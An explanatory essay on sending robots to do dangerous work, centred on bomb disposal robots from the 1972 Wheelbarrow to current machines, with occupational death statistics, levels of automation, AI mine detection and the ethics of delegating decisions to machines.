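# Sending machines to do dangerous work: bomb disposal, the case for delegation, and the risk of delegating too much

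## What it means to hand a dangerous task to a machine

Bomb disposal, which soldiers and police call explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), is the work of finding, making safe and removing bombs, shells and mines. A technician called to a suspicious package can put on a heavy protective suit and walk up to it, or stay behind cover and drive a small tracked robot to it, watching through the robot's cameras and working its arm from a control panel. Technicians have had this choice since the first bomb disposal robots appeared in 1972, and almost nobody argues for approaching in person when a robot can do the job.

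People draw two larger claims from that agreement. Some argue that if a machine should approach the bomb, machines should also do other deadly jobs, such as felling trees, driving ore trucks and carrying ammunition to the front line. Others warn that people who hand over tasks for safety go on to hand over tasks and decisions for convenience, and eventually can't take them back. A person can accept both claims. Police forces, armies, mines, airlines, hospitals and users of AI software have all handed work to machines, so the claims can be checked against real cases. Checking them requires some care over words, starting with "dangerous".

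### Which work is dangerous

Safety statisticians judge danger by what happens to the people who do the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the phrase robotics engineers often use to justify their machines, adopts the statisticians' definition of dangerous work as occupations or tasks that result in injury or risk of harm. The usual measure is the occupational injury, meaning harm from an unplanned event that arises out of or in connection with work. An injury is fatal if the worker dies within a year of the accident, according to the international definition reproduced in Our World in Data's *Fatal occupational injuries among employees*. Some researchers instead measure exposure, using a job exposure matrix, a table of job titles against hazards in which each cell records how intensely that job exposes a worker to that hazard.

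Work kills 2.93 million people worldwide each year, according to an estimate by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, reported in China Daily's *ILO: Work-related factors kill nearly 3 million a year*. Accidents cause 330,000 of these deaths and diseases 2.6 million. Another 395 million workers suffered non-fatal injuries in 2019, according to Amru's *UN report: About three million people die at work every year*. Deaths from disease have to be estimated because a death certificate for an illness such as lung cancer seldom records the person's employer. In *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases*, Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2024) estimated these deaths for 181 countries, using published findings on how much various workplace exposures raise the risk of illness.

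Accident deaths are easier to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths in the United States, down from 5,283 the year before. Eurostat reports 3,367 in the European Union in *Accidents at work claimed 3 367 lives in the EU in 2024* (2026). The Bureau will publish the American figures for 2025 on 16 December 2026, according to its calendar.

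A count grows with the number of people who do a job, so it cannot show by itself how dangerous the job is. For that the bureau calculates a rate:

rate = (deaths ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000,000

The multiplier is the number of hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. The rate for all American workers in 2024 was 3.3. The rates and deaths in the table below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The last column is a rough size for each workforce, calculated by dividing deaths by the rate.

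| Occupation (US, 2024) | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Deaths | Approximate full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 | 46,000 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 | 27,000 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 | 214,000 |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 37.8 | 14 | 37,000 |
| Refuse and recycling collectors | 37.4 | 36 | 96,000 |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 36.7 | 73 | 199,000 |
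| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 | 3,700,000 |
| Firefighters | 4.0 | 26 | 650,000 |

The death rate is a better guide than the death count to how dangerous a job is, because it measures the risk that one person takes on. Far more truck drivers than loggers die at work, but there are about 80 truck drivers for every logger. A logger's risk of dying in a given year is more than four times a truck driver's and 33 times the average worker's. The count matters for estimating how many lives a machine could save. Flawless logging robots would save about 50 Americans a year, while driverless trucks could save several hundred. Reputation is a poor substitute for either number. Firefighters, for example, die on the job at a rate not much above the average.

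Even death rates can mislead, and in small occupations they swing widely from year to year. American fishing and hunting workers suffered 42 deaths in 2020, 16 in 2022 and 24 in 2024. Nakajima and colleagues give the extreme example of elephant trainers, who are so few that one or two deaths would put them at the top of any list, although in most years none die. They also cite estimates that administrative records miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, partly because workers fear reporting them or cannot afford the time off. Some deaths in the American census also have little to do with the hazards that robots remove. Suicides and overdoses at work made up 673 of the 5,070 deaths in 2024, while explosions and fires killed 93 people.

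The bureau's table does not list bomb technicians separately, and its census would omit a technician killed clearing mines abroad because it covers only injuries that occur in the United States. A yearly rate would also hide how the danger is concentrated in the minutes beside the device, since the rest of the year is largely training, maintenance and false alarms. Nakajima and colleagues note that little data exists on injuries by work activity. The case for the bomb robot therefore rests on exposure during one task, as it will for many jobs in which a machine could take over the most dangerous part and leave the rest to a person.

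### Remote control and autonomy

A bomb disposal robot keeps the technician away from the blast, but the technician still makes the decisions. In remote control, also called teleoperation, a person at a distance decides what the machine does. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects its actions without a person deciding each one. Singh (2026) similarly describes it in *What Makes a Robot Truly Autonomous?* as the capacity to sense, decide and act without continuous human direction.

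A bomb disposal team can hand a machine the physical risk of a task, some of the judgement, or both. A technician in a blast suit who relies on a tablet to identify a fuse has given up some judgement but faces the same physical risk. A technician who operates a robot from a control panel is in less danger but still makes the decisions.

The best-known scale of automation came out of dangerous work. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate in the 1970s, and remotely driven underwater vehicles offered a way to keep them out of danger. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of such vehicles, and set out ten levels of automation. The table below paraphrases the short version that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The examples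 are imaginary and all concern the same decision, which is where to aim and when to fire a disruptor, a gun that shoots a jet of water to break up a bomb's circuit.

| Level | Division of work | Bomb disposal example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The technician picks the aim point on the camera picture and fires |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | Software marks every possible aim point; the technician picks one and fires |
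| 3 | The computer narrows the options | Software marks the best three |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | Software marks one; the technician may ignore it |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The disruptor fires when the technician presses "approve" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The disruptor fires after 30 seconds unless the technician presses "stop" |
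| 7 | The computer acts, then reports | The disruptor fires and a message follows |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | The technician must look up what happened |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports if its program so selects | A message appears only for events that the software classes as important |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | The disruptor fires with no report and no way to stop it |

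At Level 5, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. At Level 6, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, so a technician who looks away for half a minute has in effect agreed to it.

The technician is equally far from the bomb at every level, so remote control at level 1 already provides all the safety that comes from distance. A higher level needs another reason, which is sometimes also safety. Radio links fail in tunnels and behind thick walls, and if a remotely driven robot stops, someone may have to walk to the bomb after all. A robot that could finish the job alone would prevent that. Singh lists mines and disaster sites among the places where autonomous machines can work despite weak or absent links. More often the reason is speed, or a wish to have one operator run several machines.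 Those can be good reasons, but the case for sending a robot to the bomb rested on keeping the technician at a distance.

Johnson and colleagues think robot designers have relied too heavily on the scale. They point out that Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", which later writers forgot when they applied them to whole systems. A bomb robot might climb stairs at level 10 and fire its disruptor at level 1, and an average of the two would describe neither task. The order of the levels is also doubtful. Software that only lists options ranks low, but it in effect makes the decision if it leaves out the right aim point and the technician has no other way to find it. Johnson and colleagues add that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency (working without help) with self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A Roomba vacuum cleaner that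 cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient, while a Mars rover under the close control of NASA engineers has little self-directedness.

The scale is still useful despite these objections, but each level describes only one decision. The useful question about any machine is therefore which decisions it makes and who can see and stop them. Sheridan and Verplank also expected that as computers took over some human functions, the demands on the remaining ones would grow. A technician at level 6, for example, no longer aims but has to judge an unfamiliar aim point in limited time.

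### Delegation, over-delegation and human agency

Delegation is giving a task, or the decisions within it, to a machine. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), similarly defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, uses a stricter definition, in which delegation also assigns responsibility, and so accountability for the result. This is awkward when the recipient is a machine. A technician can hand the firing decision to software, but nobody can discipline the software afterwards, so the technician, the commander or the manufacturer has to take the blame. Under the simpler definition, remote control is already delegation, though a limited form of it, because the machine does the moving and the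 person keeps the decisions.

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that should govern how much a person hands over, including how bad a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Driving a robot down a corridor scores well on all three, since the operator can see a wrong turn and back up. The result of firing the disruptor is also obvious at once, but nobody can undo the shot, and for irreversible tasks they recommend stricter limits on the machine's authority. They also want trust to match what the recipient can do, and monitoring that may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events.

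Over-delegation is handing over more tasks or decisions, or keeping weaker checks, than the reasons for delegating support. It depends on those reasons rather than on whether something goes wrong. A bomb squad that let software fire without approval, merely because everyone had grown used to the robot, would be over-delegating even if no shot went wrong, while a squad that sent the robot in for good reasons and lost it to a blast would not be. People who weigh the reasons differently will disagree about where over-delegation begins. Someone who thinks bad radio links often lead to technicians making deadly walks to the bomb will accept more autonomy than someone who thinks this is rare.

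Delegating too much threatens human agency, meaning people's practical ability to decide what happens, notice errors, and reverse a delegation. The technician at level 6, for example, has a stop button, but if judging the aim point takes a minute and the countdown takes 30 seconds, the button gives very little control. Reversing a delegation is also different from undoing an action. The squad cannot unfire the disruptor, but it can go back to manual aiming next week, provided someone still knows how to aim and the equipment still allows it. The warning about convenience concerns this kind of reversal. Its proponents fear that people could keep the formal right to take a task back but lose the means to do so.

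### Three ways a delegation grows

The same machine can come to make more of the decisions. A squad might let its robot climb stairs unaided, then plan its own route, then propose an aim point, and then fire after a countdown. Each change is a small step from the one before and saves the operator some effort. Singh describes a similar progression from the supervisor's side, using a set of levels that researchers proposed for farm robots. At the lowest level, a person stays within sight of the machine. At the next, the person can do other work nearby and step in about once an hour. After that, the person looks after several robots and steps in every eight hours, and finally leaves the site and visits every three days. The crop is no more dangerous at the last level than at the first. The added autonomy saves labour, but errors may go unseen for longer.

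A machine can also be given a new task. A police force that owns a bomb disposal robot can send it into a house where an armed man has barricaded himself. The original reason for using the robot still seems to apply, since it goes where an officer would be at risk, but a mistake now affects a person in the house instead of a package. Evidence that the machine was reliable in its old job may also be of little help in judging how reliable it will be in the new one. Johnson and colleagues treat autonomy as a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. They give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American contest for driverless vehicles, in which a car could complete the course by itself and still be far from able to fetch the groceries.

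The habit of delegating can then spread to tasks that were never dangerous, because a machine does them cheaply or easily. Registered nurses in the United States die of injuries at work at a rate of 0.4 per 100,000, and supervisors of non-retail sales staff at 0.6, so preventing fatal injuries is almost no reason to delegate work in such jobs. Convenience is still a legitimate reason, and most people who let software sort their mail are not over-delegating. But danger limits delegation in a way that convenience does not. Once the machine has taken the technician's place beside the bomb, danger gives no reason to delegate further, while convenience can keep justifying more delegation because almost any task can be made a little cheaper.

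Tomašev and colleagues observe that where mistakes have serious consequences, the expense of monitoring a machine closely can make a human the cheaper choice, which limits delegation for convenience. That limit works only if people pay for the monitoring, and it is weakest where each error looks small. AI agents are an obvious place to watch for this because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* notes, they act on vague instructions and so have more discretion over how to carry them out. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. A user who lets an agent draft replies, finds them good for a month, and then lets it send them has moved from a reversible task to an irreversible one for a small gain in convenience.

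## Bomb disposal robots from 1972 to 2026

### Northern Ireland and the Wheelbarrow

When the British Army deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969, its technicians still took bombs apart by hand, much as their predecessors had in the nineteenth century. By 2007 they had attended more than 56,000 calls there and made safe over 6,300 improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs, according to *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal*, a Cranfield University thesis. The work fell mainly to ammunition technical officers, soldiers who store, repair and dispose of explosives. On 9 September 1971 an Irish Republican Army (IRA) device outside an Orange hall near Lisburn killed Captain David Stewardson, the first of these officers to die in the campaign, according to the Northern Ireland Veterans' Association's *Captain David Anthony Stewardson (RAOC)*.

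Eight bomb disposal operators had died by the end of August 1972, according to a letter that the MP Nick Hawkins read to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1998). Hawkins withheld the writer's name for security reasons, but the writer had served as a bomb disposal officer in Belfast in 1972 and later ran the Metropolitan Police's explosives section. By the same account, Army teams in Northern Ireland dealt with 4,295 incidents in 1972, or nearly 12 a day.

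Early that year the technicians had received a new tool, Robert Patterson's disruptor, code-named Pigstick. It used a small explosive charge to fire a jet of water into the bomb. The jet knocked the power source, timer and explosive apart, so the technician no longer had to understand a circuit to defeat it. But a person still had to place the muzzle within three inches of the bomb.

The bombers soon exploited this by setting timers to run out at about the moment a technician would arrive and by making more use of car bombs, against which Pigstick was almost useless. They also fitted the cars with anti-handling devices, which set off a bomb when someone moves or opens it. The Army answered the timers with "soak times", long compulsory waits before anyone approached. These waits protected the technicians, but nearly all the hand-delivered bombs then exploded, and a hoax could close a street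 for hours.

The best available response to a car bomb was to tow the car away from its target. Blast pressure drops so quickly with distance that ten metres could make the difference between structural damage and broken windows. Somebody still had to attach the rope, and although several agencies built machines for the purpose, none of them worked outside a workshop, according to the letter.

Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, a gunnery trials officer at the Army's vehicle establishment in Chertsey, adapted an electrically powered garden barrow for bomb disposal. In 1970 he had rigged a petrol mower to cut his lawn unattended, tethering it to a central post so that the line wound around the post and drew the mower inwards with each lap. The barrow had three wheels, according to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7*. Tracks soon replaced them, but the machine kept the name Wheelbarrow.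 It entered service in late August 1972 and was first used to hook tow ropes to suspect cars.

Miller then designed attachments that let the robot carry disruptive charges to a car, put them in place and back away. The last addition was a mounting for Pigstick. With the robot and Pigstick together, a team could attack a hand-delivered bomb within minutes of arriving, instead of waiting for it to go off as before. Miller never received an inventor's award, because the Ministry of Defence's awards committee held that inventing was part of his job and that the machine fell short of the "exceptional brilliance" required to waive that rule.

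Remote-controlled tracked vehicles were by then more than half a century old, but they had been designed to blow things up. Standing Well Back's *Historical ROVs*, a post on a former bomb disposal operator's blog, traces them to two French machines of 1915, one of which carried 200 kilograms of explosive at the end of a guide wire. Germany built thousands of a similar machine, the Goliath, in the Second World War. Standing Well Back's *Goliath* notes that Miller's early Wheelbarrows also delivered explosive charges, as often as they delivered disabling tools. The ability to set a charge beside a car can also be used against people, and in 2016 police in Dallas used a robot to set a charge beside a person.

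The bombers went on adapting after the robot arrived. They booby-trapped the ground around bombs and left decoys to draw soldiers in, and the Army began sending specialist search teams ahead of the technician. It also began jamming radio signals to counter radio-controlled bombs. Some changes in the bombs had causes other than bomb disposal. The letter writer attributes the rise of the car bomb to Pigstick's weakness, but the authorities had also cut off the supply of quarry explosives in 1971. The IRA turned to homemade fertiliser mixtures, which were weaker, so the bombs had to be much bulkier, and a car was the obvious way to move them.

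Bombs were far cheaper than the countermeasures against them throughout this period. Barfoot (2018), in *The Evolution of Counter IED*, estimates that a bomb that could kill a highly trained operator in Northern Ireland cost under £50 and that a typical bomb today costs under £10, while Western governments have spent billions on countermeasures. Barfoot works for Chemring, which sells such countermeasures, but the imbalance is hard to dispute. A robot helps because the defender may lose an expensive machine instead of a person.

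### Iraq, Afghanistan and the newer machines

Other countries bought the Wheelbarrow within a few years. New Zealand, which had no bombing campaign of its own, spent $154,000 on about nine in the 1970s, and its director of ordnance services compared the machine to "one club in a golf bag", as Mentiplay reported in *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'* (1978). British forces later took it to Iraq and Afghanistan. At a London conference nearly 40 years after the Wheelbarrow's debut, Lieutenant-Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy praised its simplicity and the range of tools it could carry, according to Shephard's *UK still trusts aged systems for EOD missions* (2011). He thought newer designs were giving up that range in pursuit of one machine for everything.

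Those wars used far more robots than Northern Ireland had. A single workshop in Baghdad repaired about 1,800 between April 2009 and April 2010, or roughly five a day. This suggests that troops used robots routinely, though a repair might follow a bomb blast or a broken track. The Wheelbarrow needed a vehicle and a team to move it, so armies also wanted robots that a soldier on foot could carry, such as Dragon Runner, which fits in a backpack. With an arm attached, it can dig around a suspicious object, pick it up, or place a small charge beside it, according to the British Army's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD)*. Engineers also increased the range of the disruptor. A standard one had to fire from about five centimetres away, while projectiles developed for Iraq worked from 20 to 30 metres. Barfoot points out that the choice of range also made it harder for bombers to predict where a technician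 or robot would stop.

Replacing the Wheelbarrow took a long time. Northrop Grumman first demonstrated Cutlass, the intended successor, in 2007, and Gizmodo's *CUTLASS Supreme* reported that it could disable a bomb four times faster. Cutlass took over calls in the UK, while an upgraded Wheelbarrow stayed on standby for missions abroad and was due to retire in 2020. The Army's large robot is now the T7, a 300-kilogram machine from the American company L3Harris.

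In May 2024 the British government ordered 50 T4s, a smaller model that weighs just over 100 kilograms, travels in an ordinary four-wheel-drive vehicle, and can climb stairs and work in the aisle of a bus, train or aircraft. The contract was worth £21 million, including three years of maintenance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024). The whole project costs £32 million, according to *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, a notice from DE&S, the ministry's purchasing arm. That comes to £640,000 per robot. Army and Royal Navy teams will use the T4 in the UK, Cyprus and Gibraltar.

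The T4 is still a remote-controlled machine, as Miller's barrow was, but it gives the operator a better link to the bomb. Its cameras are sharper, and its hand controller pushes back when the gripper meets resistance. This haptic feedback lets an operator unzip a bag or open a glove box by feel.

### A call-out, step by step

Suppose someone reports a rucksack left on a train in a British station. Police clear the platform and set up a cordon, and an Army team arrives with a T4 robot. The senior technician, whom the Army calls the operator, asks witnesses what they saw and when, and decides how far back people must stay and whether to wait before doing anything. No machine takes part in these decisions. They matter because a bomber who wants to kill the technician may have chosen the platform for its only safe-looking place to park.

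Next, the operator, or a second soldier at the control panel, drives the robot along the platform and into the carriage while watching the camera pictures. The operator picks the route and decides whether to check a bin on the way, since there may be a second bomb near the first. If the radio link is poor, the robot can trail a cable.

The robot moves its cameras round the rucksack before touching it, then sets down an X-ray source on one side and a detector panel on the other. The image appears on a screen behind the cordon, and the operator decides what it shows. This is the hardest judgement of the call, because a battery, some wires and a dense block might be a bomb or a radio with a packed lunch, and a bomb maker can add false components to mislead the operator.

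If the bag looks dangerous, the operator chooses a disruptor and an aim point, usually to cut the power supply off from the detonator before current can flow. While the robot holds the disruptor in position, the operator checks the line of fire on camera, warns everyone on the cordon and fires. This is level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, because the person still does everything, only from a distance.

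The robot then inspects the debris. Often someone later goes forward on foot, in the protective suit, to confirm that the explosive has separated from its detonator, look for anything the cameras missed and collect evidence for the police. The operator decides when it is safe to go, based largely on what the robot has shown. In 1978, New Zealand's two-person teams talked by telephone and recorded each move so that if one member died, the other would know what not to do next time.

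Software has begun to make some of the smaller decisions. In trials that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, ran in early 2025, robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired disruptors at them. A robot dog carried out one of the disruptions. Drones with AI looked for threats and for people straying inside the cordon. The Ministry of Defence's *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation* lists the benefits as fewer approaches by people, less effort for the operator, and quicker operations with less disruption to the public.

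Only the first of those benefits is about distance from the bomb. Saving effort also helps, because an operator who does not have to work a door handle can concentrate more on the bomb. But a bomber can wire a door to explode. If the software's task is "open the door", the operator may still decide whether to open it, with the robot working out only how to turn the handle, or the robot may make that decision itself, which could set off the device. The announcement does not make clear which happened in the trials. The difference matters little in an exercise, but in a booby-trapped house it would be the most important fact about the system.

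### The long walk

Sometimes the robot can't finish because it doesn't fit down a passage, loses its link to the operator, tips over on rubble, or lacks the dexterity to open a container. If waiting or destroying the device on the spot is unacceptable, the operator puts on a protective suit weighing tens of kilograms and approaches the device alone, which technicians call the long walk. The suit protects against fragments and some of the blast at a distance, but is unlikely to save someone handling a large bomb when it explodes.

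After the fighting with Islamic State, United Nations clearance teams in Iraq routinely made the long walk to the bomb and placed their tools by hand. *Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance* (Lodhammar and Wilkinson, 2021) describes how buildings had collapsed onto the bombs inside them, and how rubble and cost made bomb disposal robots unworkable. The teams also used heavy machinery of the kind armies have used against mines since the Second World War, but nobody had written a clear doctrine for using it against IEDs. The rule that Stevens summed up as always putting a robot in harm's way can therefore be followed only where a robot can reach the bomb and the organisation can afford to lose it.

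Much of the recent engineering is meant to remove particular reasons for the long walk. The T4 exists because the T7 was too big for confined spaces. Having only one arm is another common limitation, because opening a bag or a pipe usually takes one hand to hold it and another to pull or turn. L3Harris (2025) has fitted a T7 with two arms made by HDT Global, one strong and one dexterous, and expects operators to use them to unzip backpacks and unscrew the end caps of pipe bombs.

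In 2026 the American start-up Minerva Humanoids took the idea further with Roger, a robot shaped roughly like a person. The operator wears a virtual reality headset, sees through cameras in Roger's head, and moves Roger's two arms by moving their own. Software handles walking, balance and getting up after a fall. In the company's example, Roger would walk up to a suspicious drone on the ground, set down a portable jammer, assemble X-ray equipment, scan the drone, and carry it to a protective container. It could use the same cutters and detectors as people and climb into the same vehicles and tunnels.

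Dominic Asquith, a former member of British special forces who runs Minerva's work on hazardous operations, presents Roger as a way to avoid the long walk. The case for two hands is sound, but there is little evidence so far that Roger can use them well enough. Minerva has demonstrated it at NATO's bomb disposal centre in Slovakia, but that is still far from a purchase. 24tv.ua's *Замість сапера до вибухівки піде гуманоїд Roger* points out that Minerva has published no figures for battery life, speed, carrying capacity or the precision of the hands. A legged machine can also fall beside a bomb, a hazard that a low tracked vehicle hardly poses.

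Letting software handle balance while the operator controls the hands is sensible, since no person could approve each shift of weight in time. Engineers can test balance thousands of times on an empty floor against a clear standard of success, but the operator faces a single device, which its maker may have built to defeat the usual method. *TeLeMan*, a University College London project on legged bomb disposal robots, makes a related case, treating remote control as a compromise between an autonomous machine and a person on the spot because full autonomy remains difficult.

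Technicians may still have to make the long walk, so they need to keep the skills for it. Each call that a robot completes gives them one fewer chance to practise working by hand under pressure. Barfoot worries about "skill fade" in operating the equipment, and recommends simple controls that people can relearn quickly. Manual skills may also fade, and simpler controls would not prevent that.

### Finding mines from the air

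A bomb team usually gets a call about one object in a known place, but a mine clearance team has to search a whole field. The traditional method is a line of people with metal detectors who advance a short step at a time and dig at every signal. Drones can photograph the same field quickly, and software trained on labelled images can mark the spots that look like mines, so nobody has to enter the field until there is a map of the suspected mines.

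The software can raise a false alarm or miss a mine. A false alarm sends a deminer to dig up something like a tin can, which takes time and carries some risk. A missed mine stays in the ground after the clearance team has declared the field safe. People who had kept away because they suspected mines then plough the field, graze animals and let children play there, so a miss can leave them in more danger than no search at all. The victim may step on the mine years later, and is almost never the person who chose the software.

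The measure that matters most is the miss rate, the number of mines missed divided by the number present. Take an invented field with 200 mines, 160 on or near the surface and 40 buried or overgrown, and a detector that finds 95% of them overall:

| Mines | Present | Found | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or near the surface | 160 | 158 | 2 | 1.25% |
| Buried or overgrown | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
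| All | 200 | 190 | 10 | 5% |

A detector that finds 95% of the mines in a field of 200 leaves ten behind. The average also hides where the detector does worse. In a field where grass has grown over every mine, the same detector would miss one in five.

Flying the drone again may find fewer of the ten missed mines than the 5% miss rate suggests, because the detector missed most of them for being hard to see, and they still are. If each miss were independent, with a 5% chance, a second flight would leave half a mine on average (10 × 0.05). If the rates in the table apply again to each type of mine, about 1.6 remain. If the camera cannot see a particular mine at all, no number of flights will find it. A different sensor, such as a metal detector or ground-penetrating radar, is more useful than another flight because it fails for different reasons.

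Engineers can also lower the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Suppose that this cuts the missed mines from ten to two but raises the false alarms from 300 to 2,000. Finding each of the eight extra mines then takes more than 200 additional digs, or about 70 hours of work at 20 minutes a dig. Most people would think that worthwhile to save a leg or a life, but a clearance team with a fixed budget would cover fewer fields. Choosing a threshold therefore means weighing the risk from mines missed in cleared fields against the risk to people living beside fields the team never reaches.

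Testing can't easily remove doubt about a detector's reliability. A detector that misses 1% of mines would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding every mine in a trial of 300, so even one with a perfect score might miss a couple of mines in a field of 200. This calculation also assumes that the test field resembles the real one.

The UK's GARA project, which is developing AI mine detection, keeps a human in the loop, and the arithmetic above supports that choice. The benefit depends on which decisions the person makes, though. Someone who only approves or rejects the software's alarms will catch false alarms but never see the mines it missed. To catch those, a person has to look at the pictures that the software passed as clear, order a second search with a different sensor, or at least decide whether the evidence justifies opening the field. These decisions take time, and people running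 a programme under pressure to clear land quickly will be tempted to hand them over to the software too. Operators can see whether a disruptor has worked when it fires, but a mine detector gives its users no immediate sign that it has missed a mine.

### How many lives the robots have saved

The British Army writes that the Wheelbarrow "is believed to have saved hundreds of civilian and military lives", but gives no evidence. Hawkins told Parliament the same thing in 1998, and the minister who was refusing Miller an award agreed that the work on the machine had saved many lives. The closest thing to a calculation is in the letter that Hawkins read out. Its writer reported that bombs and other mishaps on duty destroyed over 400 Wheelbarrows, including exported ones, between 1972 and 1978, and that in many of those cases one could assume a technician would otherwise have died. The writer conceded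 that hard statistics were impossible.

The figure of 400 destroyed Wheelbarrows is slightly uncertain. Gizmodo gives "400 or so" as the number in use when Cutlass appeared. This may be a coincidence, or the same figure may have changed meaning as it was repeated. Even if bombs did destroy 400 machines, the loss of a robot is poor evidence that it saved a life. Without a robot, the team would often have waited out a soak time and let the bomb explode in an empty street. Teams also send robots to bombs that no commander would let a person approach, and they handle bombs more roughly with a robot than by hand.

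The death toll is a better check. Eight technicians died in the 20 months before the Wheelbarrow arrived and three in the 16 months after, so the monthly rate fell by about half. If the danger had not changed, there would still have been about a one in five chance of three or fewer of those eleven deaths falling in the later period.

If the earlier rate had continued to the end of 1978, about 30 more technicians would have died in Northern Ireland. The Cranfield thesis counts 20 deaths among bomb disposal teams in the whole campaign, eight of them before the robot, so between three and 12 actually died in those years. By this estimate, all the changes after August 1972 together saved between 18 and 27 technicians' lives by the end of 1978, which is many for a small unit but far fewer than 400.

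The robot doesn't account for the whole fall in deaths. Pigstick had arrived a few months earlier, soak times were in force, and the Army was writing down what it learned from each death. Most of the deaths came in the early 1970s, and the Cranfield thesis attributes the later safety above all to changes in thinking, which the Army turned into principles and rules for every call. Teams learned to ask why a bomb had been put where it was and whether someone was trying to lure them to it. The effects of the robot and the new rules are hard to separate, because a rule against approaching a bomb in person is much easier to follow when there is a robot to send.

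Later figures support the same conclusion but don't settle it. A parliamentary motion, *Army Bomb Disposal Unit* (Walker, 1993), put the unit's losses at 20 dead and 22 injured over more than 40,000 calls, or about one death per 2,000 calls. By 2007 the unit had answered more than 56,000 calls with no further deaths. The earlier rate would have predicted about eight. But the IRA ceasefires of 1994 and 1997 fell in this period, and robots were already in use during most of the first 40,000 calls.

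None of these sums includes the later wars, foreign police forces, or the soldiers and civilians who were near a bomb that a robot disrupted in time. Over half a century and dozens of countries, "hundreds" could easily be right, but there is no comparison group of similar bombs that similar teams tackled without robots. The UN's hand clearance in Iraq would be a poor comparison for a bomb on a railway platform in Belfast, because the UN teams worked in collapsed buildings on bombs that no fighter was still watching. A better comparison would need call records that list the type of device, whether the robot finished the job, and whether anyone then had to walk up to the bomb.

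## The moral and economic argument for taking people out of lethal jobs

### The principle of unnecessary risk

Armies and police forces had been sending robots to bombs for decades before Bradley Strawser, a military ethicist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed a general rule that would oblige them to. He set out this principle of unnecessary risk in a 2010 paper defending armed drones. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes the principle in full. It requires a commander who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal to choose, "other things being equal", a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose the soldier to a potentially lethal risk, unless that risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

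Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, lays out Strawser's case as an argument with three premises and a conclusion. With a bomb disposal robot in place of the drone, it runs:

1. Anyone pursuing a morally justified goal must minimise the risk to their own people, as long as doing so sacrifices no greater value.
2. Sending a robot to a bomb usually reduces the risk to the technician.
3. Sending a robot usually sacrifices no greater value.
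4. Therefore commanders are sometimes obliged to send the robot.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Jenkins thinks the duty to minimise risk is hard to dispute, and gives the example of a police department that has a bomb robot but sends a person anyway.

Bomb disposal meets every condition Strawser sets. Someone gives an order, and stopping a bomb from killing people is a good goal. Sending the robot wrongs nobody, since its target is an object. It also doesn't make the world worse. Critics of drones fear that riskless force makes wars easier to start, but having a bomb robot doesn't give police a reason to seek out more bombs. On most calls, a technician beside the bomb would add nothing that the robot's cameras and arm can't provide.

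The principle allows an exception when sending a person would add something. If the robot can't fit down a passage and waiting would endanger people who can't leave, a technician may approach the bomb on foot, provided the commander has first ruled out safer options, including waiting and blowing up the device where it lies. The phrase "other things being equal" also allows for other reasons to send a person. For instance, a force with one robot and two bombs may have to send a technician on foot to the less dangerous one.

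The exception is too loose, however. In the Second World War the Japanese navy put pilots in some of its torpedoes, with no chance of survival, for an increase in accuracy that Olsthoorn calls rather minimal. No safer torpedo could match that increase, so a literal reader might think the exception excused the pilots' deaths. Strawser could reply that the order was unjust or the goal bad. But a tiny gain in performance shouldn't justify a large risk even in a good cause, and the principle gives no way to weigh one against the other.

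### Jobs in which a condition fails

Machines do some jobs worse than people do. Strawser argues that armies must replace crewed aircraft with drones only where they can do so "without a significant loss of capability", a condition Erich Riesen quotes in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. The same condition matters in firefighting. A robot that searched a burning house at half a firefighter's speed would protect the firefighter but endanger the people inside, while a robot that hosed down an empty warehouse would protect the firefighter without endangering anyone else. The principle would require the robot at the warehouse but not at the house, so it has to be applied to each task rather than to a whole occupation.

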